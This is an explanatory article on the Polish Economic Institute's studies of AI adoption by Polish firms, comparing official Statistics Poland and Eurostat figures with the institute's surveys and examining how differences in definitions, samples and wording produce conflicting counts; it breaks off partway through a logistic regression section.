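# Polish Economic Institute research on AI use by Polish firms

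## The institute, its sources and what counts as using AI

The Polish Economic Institute (Polski Instytut Ekonomiczny, PIE) is a public economic think tank in Warsaw. Its fields include the macroeconomy, energy, behavioural economics and the digital economy. Since 2024 its analysts have examined several times how many Polish companies use artificial intelligence, which ones do, and what holds back the rest. Lesiak, Święcicki and Witczak (2025), in *AI w polskich przedsiębiorstwach* ("AI in Polish enterprises"), found that estimates of the share of firms using AI ranged from 5.9% to 16% across surveys, and attributed the spread to differences in sample, method and date. Comparing these percentages therefore requires knowing who produced them and what the firms were asked.

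### Status, money and oversight

The institute's founding Act, *Ustawa z dnia 20 lipca 2018 r. o Polskim Instytucie Ekonomicznym* (Kancelaria Sejmu, 2018), makes it a state legal person, meaning a public body with its own legal identity and finances. Under the text as it stood in November 2024, the finance minister oversees the institute. The minister appoints the director after consulting the institute's council, which is purely advisory, and can dismiss the director at any time. The minister also approves the yearly work plan, the budget and the accounts, and appoints all seven council members. Three represent the prime minister, the finance minister and the economy minister, and the other four serve four-year terms.

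This arrangement is newer than the institute. The Sejm's *Projekt ustawy o Polskim Instytucie Ekonomicznym*, the bill that Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki sent to parliament, provided for the prime minister to issue the institute's statute, which the finance minister now issues.

A yearly grant from the state budget covers the institute's running costs. The institute may also receive targeted state grants, EU funds, research contracts and income from selling research or training. The Act caps state budget spending on the institute's tasks at 15 million zlotys a year from 2018 to 2027.

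On its history page, the Polish Economic Institute dates its history to 1928, when an institute for the study of business cycles opened. The economist Edward Lipiński had proposed it in 1926, modelled on one at Harvard and attached to the national statistical office, and he ran it until the Second World War. A centre that harked back to the pre-war institute appeared only in 1961 and became an institute in 1969. In 2007 it merged with another institute, which studied the domestic market and consumption.

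On its history page, the institute describes the 2018 Act as "transforming" the merged institute into the present one. Legally, parliament liquidated the old institute and created a new one, which took over its property, debts and director. The staff also transferred, but their contracts lapsed after three months unless they received and accepted new terms. A little over half a year later, *Poland could join the G20 sooner than we think*, a CE Financial Observer interview with the then director, Piotr Arak, treated the institute as newly established, and Arak said it was finishing its "start-up phase". The institute has a fair but limited claim to a tradition dating from 1928, but the organisation that studies AI dates from September 2018.

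The institute's digital economy team does that work. Ignacy Święcicki headed the team in September 2025, with Magdalena Lesiak and Jakub Witczak as senior analysts, according to the press release for their joint paper, Polski Instytut Ekonomiczny's *Z AI korzysta mniej niż co szósta firma w Polsce* (2025). Before becoming the institute's director, Maciej Sobolewski worked on digital transformation at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre from 2017 to 2023 and briefly on digital policy at the OECD, according to CIJ Europe's *Maciej Sobolewski appointed Director of the Polish Economic Institute*.

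The link to the state matters because the institute advises on government policy and a member of the government can remove its director. Notes from Poland, an English-language news site, calls it "state-linked". The link is not evidence that the government interferes in its research. The Act does not require the minister to approve individual reports, and the institute has been willing to criticise. In June 2025, Notes from Poland reported, it warned that the lack of a coordinated national strategy was holding back AI adoption, though it acknowledged that the government was preparing one. The link seems more likely to affect which barriers to AI adoption the institute looks for. Its analysts' statutory job includes passing research to public authorities, which gives them reason to look for barriers that a ministry could remove, such as a shortage of training or finance.

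The institute may demand statistical data from Statistics Poland (GUS, the national statistical office), the social insurance institution and other public bodies, which must supply them without undue delay. It cannot obtain personal data or legally protected secrets this way. The best-known figures in its AI publications come from Statistics Poland and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, so outsiders can check them.

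### What it has published on AI in firms

The main publications, in date order, set out to answer rather different questions.

- In October 2024 the institute published a report on AI and the Polish labour market.
- In June 2025 came a report whose title begins "W poszukiwaniu" ("In search of"). Its question was how Poland should shape an AI strategy. According to Notes from Poland, the institute offered three ways in: through the layers of the technology, from hardware to applications; through the sectors where AI would matter most; or through problems such as health care, the energy transition and national security. A survey of 1,000 firms accompanied it.
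- In September 2025 Lesiak and colleagues took up four questions. What affects a firm's use of AI? How do firms that use it, or plan to, differ from the others? What motives lie behind adoption? Does AI affect employment?
- On 6 August 2026 Jakub Witczak asked, in a note in the institute's weekly bulletin, Polski Instytut Ekonomiczny's *Tygodnik Gospodarczy PIE* (2026), whether firms need trained staff before they can gain from AI.
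- In December 2026 the institute published a note on whether Polish firms are catching up with those elsewhere in the EU, and whether the benefits of AI are visible yet.

These figures can be read in different ways, and press headlines about the December note conflicted. The business magazine CEO Magazyn Polska ran *AI w polskich przedsiębiorstwach 2026. Europa zwiększa przewagę* (2026), whose headline said Europe was extending its lead, a reading based on the gap in percentage points. Three days later the Catholic news site PCh24.pl based its headline on the rate of growth when it ran a Polish Press Agency story on the same note as *Wyprzedziliśmy firmy europejskie. Polska przoduje w rewolucji AI?* (2026) ("We have overtaken European firms. Is Poland leading the AI revolution?").

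### Firm sizes and the official definition

Polish and EU statistics sort firms by the number of people working in them. Micro firms have up to 9, small firms 10 to 49, medium firms 50 to 249 and large firms 250 or more. Self-employed people with no staff count as micro firms, and a survey's results can depend heavily on whether it includes them.

Statistics Poland's yearly survey of technology use starts at firms with 10 people, so it leaves out all micro firms, which are a large share of Polish businesses by number. According to Notes from Poland, micro and small enterprises together make up over 99% of Polish businesses and 45.3% of GDP, but the official AI figures cover only those with at least 10 people.

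In official AI statistics, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) have 10 to 249 people. In the August 2026 note, Witczak presents Eurostat's adoption rate for Polish SMEs alongside SME percentages from the institute's own December 2025 survey. That survey also covered the self-employed and micro firms, and the note doesn't say how it defined an SME. The two sets of figures therefore probably describe different populations, so Eurostat's adoption rate cannot simply explain the survey results.

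As for what counts as AI, Statistics Poland conducts the Polish part of a survey that national offices across the EU run to a common Eurostat design. A firm counts as a user if it reports at least one technology from a list. In the 2024 round the list had seven entries:

- analysis of written language (text mining)
- speech recognition
- generation of written or spoken language
- recognition of objects or people in images
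- machine learning for data analysis
- automation of workflows, or help with decisions
- machines that move autonomously by observing their surroundings, such as self-driving vehicles and drones

A firm counts as using AI if it uses any one technology on the list, however little it uses it. A manufacturer with machine learning in every plant and a law office that transcribes its meetings with AI each count as one firm. With the list, respondents at least know what to consider. Lesiak and colleagues contrast it with a 2024 survey for the Ministry of Economic Development and Technology, which did not define "AI" precisely. Respondents to that survey had to decide for themselves what counted, and the researchers suspect that this distorted the answers, particularly where AI is built into another tool.

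### Three questions reported as one

"Adoption" can mean three things in the institute's publications. Statistics Poland measures the use of any listed AI technology. In its large telephone surveys of 2023 and 2024, the institute recorded whether firms had invested in AI or planned to. In September 2025, it used its Monthly Business Climate Index (MIK), a survey of 500 firms, to record the use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

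Three hypothetical firms show the difference. An accountancy whose clerks draft letters with a free chatbot uses generative AI and meets the official definition, but has invested nothing. A factory that bought a camera system years ago to spot faulty parts also meets the official definition, but would answer no to questions about generative AI and about investment this year. A retailer that has paid for a forecasting system but not yet received it has invested in AI without using it.

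The three measures are not interchangeable. Generative AI is a narrower category than the official list. Investing in AI is different from using it, and free tools have weakened the link between the two. An investment share and a higher usage share may therefore both be correct.

The labels in the September 2025 paper blur the difference between these measures. Its opening chart, on the share of firms "using" AI, shows the institute's answers on investment and generative AI beside the official figures and the ministry's. A later chart also presents investment answers as use. The text describes these firms more precisely, as firms that "carried out investments". The December 2026 note, as reported by PCh24.pl, also mixes measures. Its adoption rate comes from Statistics Poland, while its figure for EU firms that already see benefits comes from a European Investment Bank survey and covers users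 of generative AI.

### The seven sources

Lesiak and colleagues end their paper with a note on its seven sources. The table uses their numbering. Here, "telephone survey" means one in which an interviewer reads the questions from a computer (CATI).

| No. | Who ran it | When | How | How many | Sizes | What it covered on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statistics Poland | First half of each year; 2024 edition | Online questionnaire | 19,700 firms | 10 people or more, including all large firms | Use of listed AI technologies |
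| 2 | The institute | December 2024 | Telephone | 1,000 firms | 400 micro, 300 small, 200 medium, 100 large | Investment in AI |
| 3 | The institute | November 2023 | Telephone | 1,000 firms | 400 micro, 300 small, 200 medium, 100 large | Investment in AI |
| 4 | Survey for the Ministry of Economic Development and Technology | January to March 2024 | Telephone | 650 firms | 400 micro (with one-person firms), 150 small, 100 medium, no large | Use of AI, without a precise definition |
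| 5 | Statistics Poland | Early 2024 | Not stated | 5,642 industrial firms | 10 people or more | AI among other advanced technologies, and changes in staffing |
| 6 | The institute | May and June 2025 | In-depth interviews | 15 company representatives | Medium and large, all using AI | Motives, experience and effects on work |
| 7 | The institute (MIK) | September 2025 | Telephone | 500 firms | 200 micro, 150 small, 100 medium, 50 large | Use of generative AI |

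The ministry survey (number 4) was part of an EU-funded project on the digital transformation of Polish enterprises, and the institute uses it for its statistical model of which firms adopt AI. The closing note of number 5 dates the survey to early 2024, but the main text gives 2023 as the year of data collection. Both dates fall early in the spread of generative AI.

The opening chart's source line gives the ministry survey as number 1 and Statistics Poland as number 2, but those numbers refer to different surveys in the closing note's list. The series names in the chart are a safer guide.

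One-person firms are the hardest group to track across the sources in the table. Both Statistics Poland surveys cover only firms with at least 10 people, and the interviews included no firms smaller than medium-sized. The ministry survey includes one-person firms, which matters a good deal because those in its sample were more likely to use AI than firms with staff. For the institute's three telephone surveys, the paper gives the number of micro firms but leaves unclear whether they include the self-employed.

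The December 2025 survey behind Witczak's note, which is too recent for the table, did include the self-employed. It again covered 1,000 firms, and AI was only one of its subjects, since the institute also used a December 2025 survey of 1,000 firms to report on companies' finances in the January issue of its weekly, *Tygodnik Gospodarczy PIE* (Polski Instytut Ekonomiczny, 2026). A freelance programmer with a chatbot subscription could thus raise the adoption rate in the ministry's data, may or may not have been eligible for the institute's 2024 survey, and is excluded from the official statistics.

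## Official statistics: Poland's place in the EU from 2023 to 2026

Eurostat ranked Poland second to last in the EU for AI use by firms in both 2024 and 2025, ahead of only Romania. The ranking uses the official definition of AI use and excludes micro firms.

| Year | Poland (Eurostat) | Poland (Statistics Poland) | EU (Eurostat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 13.5% |
| 2025 | 8.4% | 8.7% | 20.0% |
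| 2026 | – | 17.8% | – |

The institute cited the 2024 ranking when it published its report on AI strategy in June 2025, and Notes from Poland used the ranking as the headline of its article *Poland has EU's second lowest level of AI use by firms* (2025). From 2024 to 2025, the share of Polish firms using AI rose by 2.5 percentage points, an increase of more than two-fifths, while the EU share rose by 6.5 points. The gap widened from 7.6 points to 11.6, and the Polish rate fell from 43.7% of the EU rate to 42.0%.

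The figures for 2023 are less precise. The Warsaw School of Economics (SGH) gives 3% for Poland, which could mean anything from 2.5% to just under 4%, depending on whether SGH rounded or truncated the number. That range is too wide to calculate a reliable growth rate. Eurostat's EU average that year was 8%.

SGH lists Denmark (42%), Finland (38%), Sweden (35%) and Belgium (34%) at the top of the 2025 ranking. Denmark's rate was five times Poland's.

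Using AI is easier than developing it. The Institute of Central Europe in Lublin (IES, 2026) looked at the share of firms that develop their own AI, which was 7.3% in Finland, 7.0% in Sweden and 6.6% in Belgium. Eight of the eleven Central European countries it studied had 2025 data, and Lithuania had the highest rate among them, at 4.4%. IES argues that an economy that only absorbs technology made elsewhere stays dependent, even if its adoption rate is high.

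### Why there are two Polish figures for 2025

Statistics Poland's 8.7% and Eurostat's 8.4% come from the same survey and should match, as the two offices' figures did in 2024. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the most likely one is that the figures cover different industries. The Eurostat data that IES used exclude farming, mining and finance, and if the Polish total includes even one small sector that Eurostat excludes, that would be enough to explain the difference. For example, adding a sector with 2% of all firms, of which 23% used AI, would raise 8.4% to 8.7%. A later correction to the data could also explain the difference.

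The 0.3-point difference between Statistics Poland's 8.7% and Eurostat's 8.4% barely changes Poland's distance from the EU average of 20%, but it could change Poland's rank if the next country up were only a few tenths of a point ahead. It also affects the size of the 2026 increase, which is 9.1 points from Statistics Poland's figure. Starting from Eurostat's figure gives 9.4 points, but this mixes two series.

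### The doubling in 2026

In 2026, 17.8% of Polish firms used AI, according to Statistics Poland figures reported on 21 October in wGospodarce's *AI hula! 40 proc. Polaków korzysta ze sztucznej inteligencji*. The main uses were marketing and sales (11.1% of all firms) and office work and management decisions (9.6%). These shares add up to 20.7%, so at least 2.9% of all firms, or about one AI user in six, used AI for both. Private use was far more common, with 39.8% of people aged 16 to 74 having used AI tools in the previous three months, up 17.1 percentage points in a year.

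In early December the institute compared the Polish figure with results from nine other EU countries whose statistical offices had already published data for 2026. PCh24.pl reports that the share of firms using AI had risen faster in Poland than in any of the nine in relative terms, but that the gap in percentage points was still growing. Poland had gained 9.1 points, while most of the others had gained 12 to 18 and the Netherlands about 28.

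The institute also noted that Poland's 2026 rate was below the EU's 2025 average of 20%. It used the 2025 average and took its other 2026 figures from national offices, which suggests that Eurostat had no EU average for 2026 at the time. Nine countries are too few to determine Poland's place in the 2026 ranking, and those whose offices publish early may not be typical.

### How growth can be fastest while the gap widens

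Both findings are correct. A growth rate divides the increase by the starting level, and Poland started very low. Its rise from 8.7% to 17.8% is growth of 105%. A country that started at 20% would have had to gain 21 points, reaching 41%, to match that rate.

A hypothetical country whose rate rose from 20% to 35% would have gained 15 points, the middle of the range the institute reports. Its rate would have grown by 75%, more slowly than Poland's, but the gap between the two countries would have widened from 11.3 to 17.2 points. As a ratio, though, Poland would have moved closer, from 43.5% of the other country's rate to 50.9%.

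The same arithmetic can be used to check the institute's claim. A country that gained 12 points grew proportionally more slowly than Poland if it started above roughly 11.5%, and one that gained 18 points did so if it started above 17.2%. For the Netherlands, the threshold is about 27%. Dutch small firms started from 28%, and small firms usually use AI less than larger ones, so the Netherlands as a whole must have started higher. Poland's low starting point therefore explains a good deal of its "fastest growth".

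Poland's lag can also be measured in time. Its 2025 rate was slightly above the EU average for 2023, which put it nearly two years behind. Its 2026 rate is about two-thirds of the way from the EU average for 2024 to that for 2025, a delay of roughly 16 months. But adoption elsewhere is speeding up. The EU average rose by 5.5 points in 2024 and 6.5 in 2025, and in 2026 rates rose by at least 12 points in most of the countries that reported early. When adoption elsewhere rises faster, Poland's gap in percentage points can grow even as its delay shrinks.

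The gap in percentage points is more useful to a ministry that wants to know how many firms are missing out compared with those abroad. The ratio and the delay are better measures of whether Poland has begun to catch up, and by both it has. Neither supports PCh24.pl's headline about overtaking European firms.

### Small firms

According to PCh24.pl, the institute found that the gap is growing mainly among small firms. In Poland, 13.7% of them used AI in mid-2026, compared with 45% in Sweden. Dutch small firms also nearly doubled their rate in a single year, from 28%, about twice the mid-2026 Polish rate, to 55%.

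Small firms strongly affect the national figures because they make up most of the firms in the official count. If, for illustration, four in five firms with at least 10 people are small, the Polish totals imply that about 34% of medium and large firms used AI in 2026. In the Netherlands, AI use rose by 27 points among small firms and about 28 points among all firms, an increase that a country could hardly achieve without its small firms.

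Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a working paper for the European chambers of commerce, found that SMEs lagged behind larger companies in every country studied between 2021 and 2025. Poland differs in how far its small firms lag behind small firms elsewhere, a gap that the general disadvantages of being small cannot explain.

### The 7.09% figure and a misprint

In August 2026 the institute reportedly put AI use among Polish SMEs in 2025 at 7.09%, or 35% of the EU average. In *PIE*, a short item on its website, the Warsaw Business Journal misreported the 35% as the EU average itself, giving the rate as 7% of Polish SMEs "compared with an EU average of 35%".

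Dividing 7.09 by 0.35 gives the average the institute must have used, about 20.3%. Because the 35% is rounded, the average could be anywhere from 19.97% to 20.55%, a range that includes Eurostat's 20.0% for 2025. WBJ's version more than doubles the gap between Polish SMEs and the European average, from about 13 points to 28. It also makes Polish SMEs look a fifth as likely as the average European firm to use AI, when the real figure is about a third.

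In the correct version, the institute still seems to have compared Polish SMEs with EU firms of all sizes. The 20.0% is Eurostat's overall average, which includes large firms, and these use AI much more. The average for SMEs alone would be lower, and 7.09% would be a somewhat larger share of it, so the comparison makes Poland look slightly worse than a like-for-like one would.

WBJ's headline makes a different error by stating that nearly 30% of SMEs "did not implement AI" in 2025. If 7% used AI, the share that did not was about 93%. The figure of nearly 30% is the share that named a lack of skills as a barrier.

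### Who already sees benefits

The institute used the yearly investment survey of the European Investment Bank (EIB), which is owned by the EU's member states, to judge whether firms were benefiting from AI. For the main part of the 2026 round, the EIB planned to interview around 14,300 SMEs and larger companies by telephone from March to June (EIB, 2026). The percentages below come from PCh24.pl's account. Their bases differ, which matters because most are shares of a minority of firms.

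| Result | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Already see benefits | 21% | EU firms that use generative AI |
| Already see benefits | 35% | US firms that use generative AI |
| Already see benefits | 16% | Firms in Poland, almost certainly those that use generative AI |
| Expect benefits within two years | 49% | EU firms that use generative AI |
| Expect benefits only after more than two years | 23% in the EU, 37% in Poland | Apparently the same groups of users |
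| Link AI mainly with efficiency and lower costs | 69% | European firms; unclear whether users only |
| Link AI mainly with higher sales and revenue | 11% | European firms; unclear whether users only |

Euronews' *IA générative* (2026) likewise gives the 21% as a share of the firms that use the technology. PCh24.pl does not repeat that condition for Poland and writes only of 16% "of firms", but the institute almost certainly meant users in all three cases, since it set the three numbers side by side. If 16% of all Polish firms benefited from generative AI, nearly every user would benefit, because Statistics Poland finds that only 17.8% of firms use AI of any kind. Poland would also be far ahead of the United States.

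The EIB weighted the answers to its 2025 survey by value added, meaning each firm's contribution to economic output, so a large manufacturer counted for much more than a small shop (EIB, 2025). The survey included firms with as few as 5 employees and left out finance (Ipsos, *EIB Investment Survey 2025*). The EIB's *European firms show resilience, invest in green transition* (2025) put generative AI use among EU firms at 37% in 2025, nearly double Eurostat's 20.0% for AI of every kind. The weighting helps to explain the gap, because large firms adopt AI more.

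The Polish results call for caution mainly because the sample is small. In 2025 Ipsos interviewed about 400 firms in each EU country and 801 in the United States. EIB's *Nakłady inwestycyjne polskich firm stabilne pomimo globalnych zawirowań* (2025) put Polish firms below the EU average in AI adoption. If 30% of a Polish sample of 400 used generative AI, there would be 120 users, and 16% of them would be 19 firms. The usual margin of error on such a figure is plus or minus 6 to 7 points, before any allowance for weighting, so the 5-point gap between Poland and the EU could be due to chance. The 14-point gap between the EU and the United States is much harder to attribute to chance, because both samples of users would be larger.

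Polish firms differ more clearly from the EU in their expectations. In Poland, 37% of firms expected benefits only after more than two years, compared with 23% in the EU. If the answers do not overlap, at most 47% of the Polish firms could have expected benefits within two years. The difference may exist only because late adopters have had less time to see results.

The institute also cited evidence from outside the EIB survey. Among working people in the euro area who use AI, 56% said they got more work done and 47% said the quality of their work had improved. Among those who did not get more done, the most common reason was having to check and correct what the AI produced. These are workers' own estimates, and people who find a tool useless tend to stop using it, so they are not counted.

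Forecasters expect the wider effects to take longer. In a survey by AIECE, an association of European institutes that study the business cycle, 8 of the 23 institutes that replied expected AI to raise labour productivity significantly within three years, and 20 expected it within ten. Only one expected a significant rise in unemployment within three years, and five expected it within ten. The Polish Economic Institute concluded that the benefits are for now easier to see in individual firms than in whole economies.

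Colajanni's results are a little more encouraging, showing a positive and statistically significant link between AI adoption and labour productivity in Europe. The link is strongest for image recognition and process automation. The paper uses a fixed-effects regression, which controls for lasting differences between the units compared but cannot rule out that productivity rose first and gave firms the money and staff to adopt AI.

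## The institute's telephone surveys and why the counts disagree

In November 2023 and again in December 2024, the institute surveyed 1,000 firms by telephone about investment in AI. Lesiak and colleagues report that 8% of firms invested in AI in 2023 and 9% in 2024. That rise is too small to distinguish from chance, because two random samples of 1,000 firms can easily differ by up to 2.4 percentage points when nothing has changed. The institute saw a marked change only among micro firms. The share of medium firms that had invested in AI or planned to do so fell.

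The results varied far more by industry than by year. In the December 2024 survey, 31% of firms in information and communication technology had invested in AI, compared with 7% of industrial firms and 2% of construction firms. The paper does not give the number of firms in each industry. If only 50 of the surveyed firms were in information and communication technology, the true share could be from 18% to 44%, but even 18% is well above the other two shares. The difference between industrial and construction firms is less certain.

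### How firms rate AI investment

The institute's June 2025 report on AI strategy also covered firms' opinions of AI investment. Notes from Poland reports that 55% of micro and small firms called it "not at all important" or "rather unimportant", compared with 29% of medium firms and 27% of large ones. The article gives no date for the survey, only its size of 1,000 firms. The figures probably come from the December 2024 survey, which covered the same number of firms, asked about AI investment and took place half a year before the report came out.

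Among large firms, 37% called AI investment important, as did 35% of medium firms, 21% of small firms and 25% of micro firms. The difference between small and large firms is too big to be due to chance. Still, most large and medium firms did not call AI investment important, and 36% of each group took neither side or gave no answer.

Because the question was about investment, the 55% says more about firms' willingness to spend money than about their use of AI.

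### Did the institute weight the answers?

Micro and small firms make up over 99% of Polish businesses but only 70% of the institute's samples. The institute interviewed extra medium and large firms to draw conclusions about them separately. To estimate a figure for all Polish firms from such a sample, a statistician weights the answers so that each large firm counts for less and each micro firm for more. Lesiak and colleagues do not describe any weights.

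For one of the surveys, the percentages in the institute's opening chart help explain why the counts disagree. The chart shows the institute's figures next to the official ones, which leave out micro firms.

| Firm size | Statistics Poland, 2024: uses AI | Institute, December 2024: invested in AI | Institute, September 2025: uses generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | – | 10.0% | 13.6% |
| Small | 3.9% | 8.0% | 13.1% |
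| Medium | 10.4% | 6.5% | 19.1% |
| Large | 33.0% | 11.0% | 21.0% |

The 9% total published for the December 2024 survey appears to be an unweighted share of the sample. The rates for each size of firm work out to 40 of the 400 micro firms (10.0%), 24 small firms, 13 medium and 11 large. That is 88 of the 1,000 firms surveyed, or 8.8%, which rounds to 9%. Weighting by size would have brought the total close to the micro firms' 10%, because nearly all Polish firms are micro firms. The error is only about one point because the rates for the four sizes are close together.

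The September 2025 percentages do not convert to whole numbers of firms. The index survey covered 500 firms, of which 50 were large, and 21.0% of 50 is 10.5. The same calculation for the 150 small firms gives 19.65. Either the institute weighted these answers, perhaps by industry, or the groups were not exactly the size it published. In the release for that month's index, Polski Instytut Ekonomiczny's *MIK* (2025), the institute says the sample covers four size groups and five industry groups, and calls it "representative" without explaining the word. The sample cannot match the mix of firm sizes in Polish business, because one in ten of its firms is large, a much higher share than in the country as a whole.

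### Generative AI in September 2025

The institute omitted the answers on generative AI from its September 2025 index release and published them two weeks later in the paper by Lesiak and colleagues. The paper highlights the results for medium firms (19%) and large firms (21%).

In its press release for the paper, Polski Instytut Ekonomiczny dropped the word "generative" and wrote that AI was being used more and more widely in these two groups. The evidence for growth among large firms is thin. The December 2024 survey had put them at 11%, but with 100 firms in one sample and 50 in the other, a 10-point difference could be due to chance. The increase among medium firms, from 6.5% to 19.1%, is too large to be due to chance, but part of it may be due to the change of question, since the first figure measures investment in AI and the second measures use of generative AI.

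The same press release says in its opening paragraph that micro and large firms use AI most, and in a heading that AI is becoming common mainly in medium and large firms. The first statement fits the December 2024 results and the second fits those from September 2025. Both surveys are weak evidence on this point, because random samples of these sizes would often show differences as large as these even if all four size groups had the same true rate. Only the official survey shows a clear rise in AI use with firm size.

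The institute seems not to have repeated the question. A year later, the extra September question in Polski Instytut Ekonomiczny's *Miesięczny Indeks Koniunktury* (2026) was about access to outside finance. The institute's December 2025 survey asked what held firms back from AI.

### Are the firms without AI unusually Polish?

Lesiak and colleagues write that 89% of the firms that neither invested in AI in 2024 nor planned to in 2025 were wholly Polish-owned. The paper doesn't give the share of all surveyed firms that were wholly Polish-owned, so readers can't tell from this figure whether those firms were more likely than others to avoid investing in AI.

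Suppose that 850 of the 1,000 firms neither invested nor planned to. Then about 757 of them were wholly Polish-owned and 93 had some foreign capital. The 89% is compatible with very different situations:

- If 890 of the 1,000 firms were wholly Polish-owned, then 133 of those 890 invested or planned to, which is 15%. Of the 110 firms with foreign capital 17 did, which is also 15%. Ownership makes no difference.
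- If 860 firms were wholly Polish-owned, 12% of them invested or planned to, compared with 34% of the firms with foreign capital. Ownership now looks very important.

Which of the two is right depends on a difference of 30 firms in the make-up of the sample. Readers need the share of investors among Polish-owned firms and the share among the others. Lesiak and colleagues say that foreign-owned firms reported AI investment more often and that they tested differences for statistical significance, so the direction is probably right, but the 89% figure adds no evidence for it.

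Even a real difference would not show that ownership was the cause, because firms with foreign capital also tend to be larger and to trade more across borders. When the institute modelled the ministry survey data, it found no significant effect of ownership.

Two other results from the December 2024 survey have the same weakness. Half of the firms with AI did business abroad and 23% neither did nor planned to, but there are no matching figures for firms without AI. Of the firms with the lowest expected revenue, up to 50,000 zlotys, 89% neither invested in AI nor planned to. Since only 9% of all firms invested in 2024, the equivalent share for the whole sample could have been as high as 91%. The authors report a significant link between revenue and investment, but the 89% figure alone does not show one.

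### Why large firms score 11% in one survey and 33% in another

The counts differ most for large firms. For 2024, Statistics Poland found that 33% of them used AI, while the institute found that 11% had invested in it.

Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap between 11% and 33%. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found and n the number of firms. With p = 0.11 and n = 100, the margin is 6 points either way, so the true share of investors should lie between about 5% and 17%. If the true share were 33%, a sample of 100 would contain 11 or fewer investors less than once in 100,000 tries. The official survey covers every large firm, so sampling error hardly affects its 33%.

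The September 2025 figure is much less precise. With 21% of 50 firms, the margin of error is 11 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 32%. That range includes the institute's own 11%, and the official 33% is just above it. The institute would have to interview about 255 large firms to reduce the margin to 5 points.

Timing doesn't explain the disagreement either. Statistics Poland collected its data in the first half of 2024 and the institute in December, when AI was more widespread, so the institute should have found more AI use.

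The wording of the questions explains much of the disagreement, since firms can use AI without investing in it and many invest in nothing at all. In the institute's September 2026 index, 59% of firms had made no investment of any kind, and only 55% of large firms had any investment spending. The counts also depend on how much use qualifies as adoption. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, found in a 2026 survey that 38% of firms made significant or moderate use of AI, and that another 33% used it very rarely or as an experiment. Including the second group raises the adoption rate from 38% to 71%.

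But wording cannot fully explain why the counts disagree, because the gap is reversed among small firms. The institute found that 8.0% of them were investing in AI, about twice the 3.9% that Statistics Poland found using it. If firms that invest in AI are a subset of those that use it, the institute's figure should be the lower one, and with 300 small firms in the sample, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The institute's survey was later, which may explain part of the difference. It also gave no list of technologies, so some owners may have counted ordinary software as AI. Firms interested in technology may also have been more willing to take part.

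Differences in who answers the surveys could explain both gaps. The owner of a small firm knows what the firm has bought. In a company with 2,000 employees, the manager who picks up the phone has to answer on the spot and may not know about a forecasting tool in the logistics department. Statistics Poland's questionnaire is online, so a large company can pass it to someone who knows. This explanation is inferred from how the two surveys work, and the institute has not tested it.

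The mix of firms in the sample seems to explain only a small part of the 22-point gap. If 15% of the large firms interviewed should have been in information and communication technology but only 5% were, that would lower the result by 2 or 3 points, at the investment rates the institute found for each industry.

The two surveys differ in opposite directions for small and large firms, so their totals are closer than their rates for each size of firm. The three official rates average to the official total of 5.9% if about 80% of firms with at least 10 people are small, 17% medium and 3% large. With the same proportions, the institute's December 2024 rates average 7.8%.

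### Use that managers do not report

Lesiak and colleagues give another reason to distrust the counts. In their 15 interviews, they often heard that employees had started using AI on their own, before the board had made any decision about it. A production manager in light manufacturing credited young employees with bringing AI in. The researchers conclude that a large firm with no official AI tool may report no use even though its staff use AI, and that real use is probably higher than the statistics show.

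This is plausible, but it would lower all the counts more than it would explain the gap between them. A manager who doesn't know what the staff are doing will leave it out of the official questionnaire too. Employees' own use of AI widens the gap only because a question about investment excludes free tools even when the manager knows about them. In one of the interviews, a production director in heavy industry described AI use as a grassroots movement that the company then decided to put in order and make secure with a business contract. The company already had AI users but had no investment in AI until that contract, though its employees may have been doing the same work before and after it.

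Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this is. All the firms interviewed already used AI, so the interviews also cannot show how many firms that say they don't use AI have employees who do.

### The study that found 23%

*Sztuczna inteligencja w firmach* ("Artificial intelligence in firms"; Brohs, Łubińska and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher figure, with 23% of firms using AI in their business processes. Another 13% planned to use it or saw potential in it, 27% were undecided and 37% saw no potential. The study was done for the Polish Agency for Enterprise Development and the Jagiellonian University.

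The researchers surveyed 1,822 employers from June to September 2025, mostly by telephone and partly in person. They used a stratified random sample, dividing firms into groups and sampling at random within each. The respondents were owners, company presidents, managing directors and heads of IT. With so many firms, the margin of error is about 2 points, which is too small to explain why the result is more than twice the official 8.7% for 2025.

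The choice of firms probably explains much of the difference. The study covered only 12 industries, which the researchers chose for having the greatest potential for AI. They also deliberately defined AI broadly, including expert systems, robotics, translation and transcription. Brohs and colleagues do not present their 23% as a national rate, and describe AI use as niche in the economy as a whole.

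The study is more useful for comparing use with spending, because it covers both for the same firms. Firms that used AI or were considering it made up at most 36% of the sample, and 30% of them had set aside part of their 2025 budget for AI projects. So no more than about 11% of all the firms surveyed had an AI budget, less than half the share that used AI. The most common tools were free and publicly available, and 64% of users relied on them. In industries well suited to AI, then, asking about spending gives roughly the rate the institute found in December 2024, and asking about use gives twice that rate. Among large firms, however, the official rate is three times the institute's, so wording alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap there.

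## Which firms use AI and what holds back the rest

The ministry survey of early 2024 did not define "AI", so it is a weak guide to how many Polish firms use the technology. It is more useful for comparing firms that said they used AI with firms that said they did not, and the institute's September 2025 paper relies mainly on it for that comparison.

KPMG's *Advancing the Digital Transformation of Polish Enterprises* (2024) contains the survey's full results. In each of the 650 firms, interviewers spoke to the person who decides on digital tools, usually the owner in the smallest firms. The survey listed AI alongside office software, cloud services, communication tools and security software, and 16% of firms said they used AI. The rates that Lesiak and colleagues give for each size of firm work out to 64 micro, 22 small and 20 medium firms. These 106 AI users are a small sample for studying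 how adopters differ from other firms.

### The regression

Simple comparisons can mislead because traits go together. Firms with foreign customers, for instance, also tend to be larger and to own more software. The institute therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how AI use varies with one trait while the other traits in the model stay the same:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

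Here p is the probability that a firm uses AI, each x is a trait of the firm, and each b is a coefficient estimated from the data. The odds are p / (1 − p), so a firm with a 16% chance of using AI has odds of 0.19, or about one to five.

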